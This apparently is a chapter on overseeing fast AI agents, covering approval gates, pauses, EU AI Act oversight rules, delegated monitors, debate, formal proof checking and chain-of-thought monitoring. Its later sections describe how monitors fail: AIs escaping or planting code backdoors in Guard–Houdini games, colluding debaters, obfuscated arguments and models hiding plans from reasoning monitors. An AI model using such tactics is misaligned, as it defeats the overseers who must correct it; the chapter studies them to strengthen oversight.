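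At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, so the pause probably helped by interrupting the feedback between programs. This was a single event with no comparison case, so we can't know how far prices would have fallen without the pause.

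The pause covered only one market. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares that afternoon were made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values shortly before, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes, which is long enough for people to look at the situation.

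Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such automatic stop on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, technicians had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the new software's instructions reactivated. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the market, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

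Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unintended positions had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. A gate that enforced the limit would have needed almost no information about the cause of the error.

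Rolling back made the failure worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and the old code then started running on those too. An emergency rollback is itself a consequential action, and it helps only if the earlier version is safe under current conditions.

### When monitoring comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee, whose condition for timely alarms appeared in the previous section, also have a result about irreversible events, such as deleting a production database or sending a payment. They assume that such events arrive at random at an average rate Λ. The chance of at least one within time T is then:

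1 − e^(−ΛT)

In the example of a coding agent, irreversible events occur at a rate Λ of one per day, so the chance of at least one within a day is 63%. According to the result, changing the number of monitors, the alarm threshold, the sampling schedule or the power to intervene does not affect this chance, and only removing the agent's access to the dangerous action lowers it.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that the event takes no time and that nothing an overseer does during operation changes Λ. An earlier chapter states the same idea as an axiom, that review can't intercept an irreversible action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption. Their simulation agrees with the conclusion, but they acknowledge that this is only because it generates the events independently of the monitors.

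An approval gate can break the assumption by putting time between the agent's decision and the point of no return. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, and count settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commitments as prevention because these change what the agent can do. But they list human approval triggered by an alarm among the measures that don't help. The difference is whether the gate is closed by default. A reviewer can stop the first bad payment if every payment above $10,000 waits for approval, but if payments wait only after a monitor raises an alarm, the first bad one may go through before there is anything for the monitor to detect.

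The protection a closed gate gives still depends on its reviewer's judgment. If the reviewer refuses 90% of the harmful irreversible actions, the chance that at least one goes through within a day falls from 63% to 9.5%. Making such actions unavailable to the agent reduces that chance to zero.

Some systems hold an action for a fixed time and then release it unless somebody objects. When the review queue is long, the hold can expire before the reviewer reaches the action. With a 30-minute hold and the reviewer described earlier, fewer than 1% of actions go ahead unreviewed at 50 requests an hour, but 61% do at 59 requests an hour. A gate that requires approval would delay those actions instead of releasing them unreviewed.

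The gate must also cover every route to the action. Romanchuk and Bondar make this a condition of their framework, along with a rule that no effect may occur before the decision is recorded. An agent whose payment tool needs approval can get around the gate if it also controls a browser logged in to the bank. Romanchuk and Bondar would therefore also require a review when an agent gains a new power, for example by installing a payment connection, even if it hasn't yet paid anyone, and that one decision may replace hundreds later.

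A confirmation box is an approval gate only if the agent can't click it. *Affora* (2026) found that extra confirmation steps in an interface made tasks more work for agents that operate computers, but it didn't measure whether the steps made the agents safer.

When an approval gate presents actions one at a time, the reviewer can miss harmful combinations. Overwriting a database is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting a backup does no harm while the database is intact. The reviewer might approve both, and the original data would then be unrecoverable.

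Monitoring can also help without a gate, if there is some warning of trouble and the overseer can revoke the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent develops a fault that makes it take an irreversible harmful action once an hour on average. In the previous section, an overseer who sampled 1% of actions needed 46 minutes to notice a change, and one who checked them all needed 37 seconds. If each stopped the agent as soon as they noticed, the chance that it had already taken such an action would be 54% for the first and 1% for the second. Nagaraj and Lee's assumption excludes this case, although revoking permissions is one of the runtime measures they list. Their result therefore holds for disasters that come without warning and pass through no gate, but not for irreversible actions in general.

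### The cost of waiting, and the danger of stopping

Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause $10,000 of damage, and a reviewer catches 90% of these. Each review then prevents $9 of damage on average. Suppose also that an hour of the agent's time is worth $60. At 50 requests an hour, the queue takes 6 minutes and waiting costs $6 per request. At 59 requests an hour, the queue takes an hour and waiting costs $60. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, the gate is worth having only at the lower rate.

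Each request also delays the others. If the load rises from 50 requests an hour to 51, the extra request is answered in less than 7 minutes on average, but total waiting rises by 40 minutes per hour. Adding a gate "just in case" therefore slows the reviews that matter most. If 100 actions an hour could be gated but only ten are irreversible, gating them all creates a backlog that keeps growing, whereas gating only the ten gives an average response time of 1.2 minutes.

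An approval can also go out of date during a long wait. For example, a reviewer may approve a transfer based on an account balance that changes before the transfer goes through. The gate should check that the conditions behind the approval still hold before it releases the action.

Du and colleagues list several ways to run a group of agents while a decision is pending. The agents can carry on with reversible work and wait only before irreversible steps, or the operator can slow selected tasks. The human can also have a deadline, after which another authorised member may decide. A deadline limits the delay, but if that member is an agent, the action may go ahead without a human decision.

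Pausing an agent is safe only if the situation doesn't change while the agent is stopped. If the agent is stabilising an unstable system, errors grow during the pause, just as a balanced stick falls when the hand under it stops moving. Stopping halfway through a task can also be worse than finishing it, for example when a program has taken money out of one account but not yet put it into another.

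The flash crash shows that pausing can do harm when many systems do it at once. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after sharp price moves so that staff could assess the risks. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market and contributed to the trades at a penny. Knight also remained exposed after its orders stopped, because it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

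An operator should decide in advance what state an agent stops in. For a trading agent, this might mean refusing orders that increase its positions but allowing orders that reduce them. For a vehicle, it might mean pulling over rather than stopping in the middle of a motorway.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

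These duties let a system act first if people can intervene, so they don't amount to a general approval gate. The article's clearest gate applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two reviewers who can each check 60 matches an hour can therefore clear only 60 an hour between them.

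The article sets no maximum reaction time, queue length or information rate. It requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves providers to work out whether an overseer could press the button in time. Technical standards might eventually supply more detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline shows that, as of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned quality management.

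Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The stand-alone systems are in fields that include employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delayed the rules and left the Act's underlying problems in place.

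Many agents may fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, because the classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. A coding agent with permission to delete a company's only database could therefore fall outside the article, while a program that only ranks job applications falls within it.

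## Delegation: letting faster systems watch for the human

Gates and pauses slow an agent down enough for a person to keep up. The other option is to leave the agent at full speed and use a *delegated monitor*, an automated system that watches the agent for the human and reports only part of what it observes. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers typically use one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning.

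Delegation splits the oversight loop into a fast loop between the monitor and the agent and a slow loop between the monitor and the human. The human writes a *specification* (a statement of what the agent may and may not do) and decides the cases that the monitor escalates.

The data-rate theorem then applies to each loop separately. If an agent's errors double every ten milliseconds, an overseer has to take in more than 100 bits per second about them, which is too fast for a person's deliberate judgement but easy for a program. The specification may also slowly go out of date. If the resulting mismatch doubles every week, the human needs just over one bit a week to correct it. As with automated tests, the human still has to catch any kind of error that the monitor can't recognise.

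### Amplifying a small regulator

Under Ashby's law, a human with few responses can't absorb much variety directly. But a regulator can use its limited capacity to choose or build a larger regulator, a two-stage approach Ashby described in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Genes, for example, can't encode a response to every danger an animal will meet, but they can build a brain that learns the responses.

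A person who picks one of 1,024 possible monitors supplies 10 bits of information, once. If that monitor then responds correctly to 1,000 bits of events per second, it handles 3.6 million bits in its first hour. This is consistent with the law because the monitor has its own channel to the agent and its own responses. The person's 10 bits only determine which monitor is used. If none of the 1,024 suits the agent, or the person picks badly, the monitor repeats the resulting mistakes as fast as it responds.

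### A fast layer and a slow layer

*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows when such a division of labour helps. In its example, a mountain biker uses fast, coarse reflexes for bumps, which are felt only when the wheel hits them, and slow, accurate planning for turns, which are visible in advance.

In their model, each disturbance pushes the bike away from the middle of the trail, and a controller pushes it back. If the correction comes T steps after the disturbance takes effect and the controller receives R bits per step, the worst error per unit of disturbance is at least:

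max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

The first term measures the harm from delay, and the second measures the harm from a low data rate. A rider who sees a turn early enough has a T of zero or less, so delay does no harm.

To see what layering gains, suppose a fast controller has a delay of one step and handles 1 bit per step, while a slow one has a delay of 20 steps and handles 5 bits per step. Suppose also that bumps are a tenth as large as turns, and that the rider sees turns at least 20 steps ahead.

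| Arrangement | Error from bumps | Error from turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller for both | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Slow controller for both | 2.0 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Fast for bumps, slow for turns | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The combination does about five times better than the fast controller alone. But if the rider saw turns only ten steps ahead, the slow layer would add an error of 10, and the fast controller would do better by itself. By analogy, a slow human layer helps with things an overseer can foresee, such as a planned change in the agent's task, but does little about surprises.

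Eye movements show the same division. A reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, while visual tracking takes about 100. Anyone can check this. A hand moved from side to side blurs at one or two cycles per second, but a hand held still looks sharp while the head shakes at up to about 20 cycles per second.

Nakahira and colleagues also had people steer along a winding trail on a screen. The error with both bumps and turns correlated at 0.57 with the sum of the errors from runs with bumps alone and turns alone, which moderately supports treating the layers separately. In the model, errors add up but don't grow by themselves, so it understates how much error delay causes when the system being controlled is unstable.

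Engineers have used this pattern for decades. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, describe aircraft in which a slow layer plans the route and a fast one applies simple corrections. The slow layer sends down a path, and the fast layer sends back only how far the aircraft is from it. With an AI agent, the human would send down a specification, and a faster system would report deviations from it. Their basic model leaves out disturbances and uncertainty about the system being controlled, and they list how to treat both systematically as an open problem.

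The person who writes the specification also has to allow for the monitor's imprecision. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) gives the planner limits that may be tighter than the real ones, so that the fast layer stays within the real limits. If an agent must never owe more than $10,000, and its monitor can let it overshoot by $500 before reacting, the specification should set the limit at $9,500.

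### Setting a target instead of judging each action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, reduce the human's part to very little. The human chooses α, the largest acceptable share of actions that break a rule. Several automated overseers, which can be weaker than the agent, score each action the agent proposes and also score a safe default, such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the default's, the larger its penalty. The system then picks the action with the highest value of:

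usefulness to the agent − λ × penalty

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05. Adding up these changes over T actions gives:

share of violations = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT)

Once λ is high enough, the system always chooses the safe default, so λ can't keep rising. The last term therefore can't stay above zero as T grows, and in the long run the share of violations is at most α. This holds even if an opponent chooses the situations. Overman and Bayati ran tests on coding tasks with a stronger agent they had set up to misbehave. Weaker overseers restrained it, and the violation rates came close to the targets.

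The guarantee requires a safe default and a person or system that recognises each violation after it happens. It also limits only the average rate of violations. An overseer who sets α at 1% accepts that one action in a hundred may break the rule, and any of those violations could be disastrous.

### What the human can still learn

By the data-processing inequality, the human can learn no more about the agent from the monitor's output than that output contains. If a monitor misses one harmful action in ten, a person who sees only its alarms will miss at least as many, however carefully he reads them. To find the missed actions, he needs information that doesn't come from the monitor, such as a random sample of the actions it didn't flag.

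This limits what the human knows, but not how well the monitor controls the agent. A monitor that blocks a fraudulent payment within a millisecond prevents the loss even if nobody reads its report. The human needs the information to judge whether the specification and the monitor are any good.

Monitors can also work in stages. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a second. A monitor that uses little compute passes on one in 1,000 to a more thorough monitor, which passes on one in 100 of those to a human. The human gets 36 cases an hour, about as many as one person could review in the earlier estimate. But if each stage passes on 95% of the harmful actions it receives, about 90% reach the human, and a third such stage would lower that to about 86%.

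Adding monitors side by side, so that any one of them can raise the alarm, works better if they fail independently. If each independently misses 10% of harmful actions, two together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, two miss 5.3%, three miss 5.01%, and adding more never brings the rate below 5%.

A monitor is likely to share the agent's blind spots when the two are copies of the same model or learned from similar data. If the agent wrongly classifies a command as harmless, a copy of it acting as monitor will probably do the same. A simple rule that blocks all transfers to unknown accounts may be less sophisticated than a language model, but it makes different mistakes.

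Somebody also has to watch the monitor, and a second monitor would need watching too. This regress can end if each level is smaller or simpler than the one below it and the last is simple enough for people to check directly. People can test a monitor by planting harmless violations, as they would for a silent sensor, but this tests it only on the kinds of violation they thought to plant.

### Checking without redoing the work

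A monitor that has to repeat all of the agent's thinking needs as much computing power as the agent, but checking an answer can take much less. Multiplying two tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found that three million are enough to test a claimed answer. The checker multiplies the claimed answer by a random column of zeros and ones. It then multiplies the second original table by the same column, multiplies the first table by the result, and compares the two final columns. A wrong answer fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing twenty independent tests is less than one in a million.

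Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea into the *interactive proof* in the 1980s. A weak verifier puts random questions to a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. For example, the prover might claim to know what a certain polynomial adds up to over all settings of 30 yes-or-no variables, of which there are about a billion. Both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, and proceed as follows:

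1. The prover states the total and sends a short polynomial showing how it depends on the first variable.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total, and then fixes the first variable at a random number.
3. They do the same for each remaining variable. A prover who began with a false total has to send a false polynomial, which agrees with the true one at only a few points, so the random number almost always leaves him with another false claim to defend.
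4. After 30 rounds, every variable has a value. The verifier calculates the original polynomial once and compares.

If no variable appears to a power above three and the prime has 19 digits, a false total passes the checks with probability below one in 10^16. The verifier does 30 short checks and one calculation instead of a billion calculations. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, although the prover may need an enormous amount of time. The method requires an exact mathematical statement and questions that the prover can't predict.

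A checker can test a *probabilistically checkable proof* without exchanging messages with its writer. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that the writer of an ordinary mathematical proof can rewrite it so that a checker can test it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. Johan Håstad later showed that three bits are enough to reject a false proof almost half the time while nearly always accepting a correct one. Repeating the test twenty times requires reading 60 bits and leaves a false proof about a one-in-a-million chance of passing every time.

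This works because the new form spreads every mistake over the whole text. For example, the messages 101 and 100 differ in one place out of three. Each can be rewritten as a list that records, for each of the eight possible selections of places, whether the selected digits contain an odd number of ones. The two lists differ in four of their eight entries, so reading one entry at random tells them apart half the time. Longer messages that differ in one place also give lists that differ in half their entries.

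An agent's ordinary log doesn't have this property. If one line in a million is bad, reading 60 random lines has a 0.006% chance of finding it. For so few reads to be enough, the agent would have to encode its record specially and commit to it before the checker chose where to look. Even then, the proof would show only that the record satisfies some exact condition, which somebody still has to write.

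### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. Suppose an agent reports the total of 1,048,576 payments and its opponent disputes it. In each round, the agent gives a total for each half of the disputed payments, the judge checks that the two add up to the disputed total, and the opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong. After twenty rounds, one payment is left, so the judge only has to check twenty additions and look up one payment.

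With perfect players, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle any problem that has an interactive proof. But the opponent must be able to find the wrong half and want to expose it, and the judge must get the last step right. The original theory also let the honest side use unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this assumption in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest side needs little more computation than the task itself, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more, and the person judges only a fixed number of points. This version assumes that someone can write the task as an explicit series of steps, some of which require human judgement.

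A dishonest debater may instead divide a false claim into many plausible parts, so that even the honest side can't tell which part is false. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. According to Overman and Bayati, in 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the conditions under which debate stays reliable despite such arguments. One side proposes the parts, and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. This works only if tiny errors in those estimates don't change the conclusion.

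### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed how far delegated checking can go. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI system Claude and published it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which generally takes a computer. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that no paper accompanied the proof.

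At ten words a line and 238 words a minute, reading the proof once would take nearly 12,000 hours, or about six working years. The program con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One day after publication, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

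1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
4. Several independent checkers accept every step of the proof.

Machines did nearly all the work on the last three, but people had to judge the statement, which is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal version is two lines long and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had carefully vetted. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain everything the proof claims, including its extension to related functions, and 175,185 others support them.

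A verdict of "correct" is only one bit, so by the data-processing inequality mathematicians can learn very little from it. They learned that the hypothesis is true but not why, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the ideas. One trustworthy bit may be enough for an overseer who only has to accept or refuse a result.

The question of who checks the checker also arises for Lean. Lean relies on a small trusted program, its kernel, and its developers recommend running other checkers as well, in the hope that they don't share its bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026 and found several in the kernel and the other checkers. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That proof relies on standard set theory, so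 the series of checks ends in assumptions that mathematicians have examined for a century.

### Why most agents have no theorem to check

Even in mathematics, the human share of the work can be large. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A true statement that differed from the intended theorem would be more dangerous, because a correct proof of it would pass every automatic check.

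The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might assume that it does.

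Most tasks for agents are much harder to specify than a theorem. "Deal with my email sensibly" has no formal definition, and two people might disagree about whether an agent had done it. Whether an invoice is genuine depends on facts about the world that a proof can't establish. Unlike a proof, an agent's plan can also become outdated before anyone has checked it, for example because a customer's situation has changed.

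Parts of a task often do have a specification. A program can verify that an agent follows rules such as paying only approved accounts or never writing outside a certain folder, so the human has to judge only what the rules leave open. The rules should come from someone other than the agent. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so whoever wrote the proof couldn't make the job easier by changing the statement.

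### Testing weak overseers against strong agents

Where no proof is available, the monitor has to use judgement. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable AI assistant about difficult questions. People with the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

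Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the difference in ability. Language models played four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from getting away with something. General ability was each model's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, on a public website where people compare chatbots. Engels and colleagues fitted curves to the results and used them to estimate the Guard's chances against a Houdini 400 points stronger, allowing for intermediate Guards if these helped:

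| Game | The Guard's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because their altered programs worked more often. Their working hidden faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

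The intermediate Guards form a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose the target is 800 points stronger than the first Guard, and that the Guard has a 400-point advantage between equally able models. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives the whole chain a 9% chance of success with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 23% with ten. If the Guard has no advantage between equals, the chance is highest with a single step, at about 1%, and each extra step lowers it.

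These are estimates for simple games, and the models deceived only because Engels and colleagues told them to. The calculation also assumes that each link succeeds or fails independently. If each trusted model passes a blind spot to the next, all the links in a long chain could fail together.

Other tests of debate have had better results when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had human judges answer questions about a story that only the AI debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker AI judges in tasks like this one, but had mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would remove the competition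 the method depends on.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads it may discover a harmful plan before the agent carries it out, which can give the slow layer the advance warning it needs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, since it lets some misbehaviour through, and warned that it might be fragile.

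In March 2026, models still had little control over what their reasoning showed, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented as reassuring. By November, the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Further training, by trial and error or on text from other models, can increase its control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would do, but OpenAI's researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

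The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion after testing frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The agent writes its own reasoning, so this is another case of an agent shaping its own reports. If it plans without writing the plan down, it can produce as much text as before, but the text contains less information about what it will do. The monitor then needs other evidence, such as a separate record of the agent's actions.
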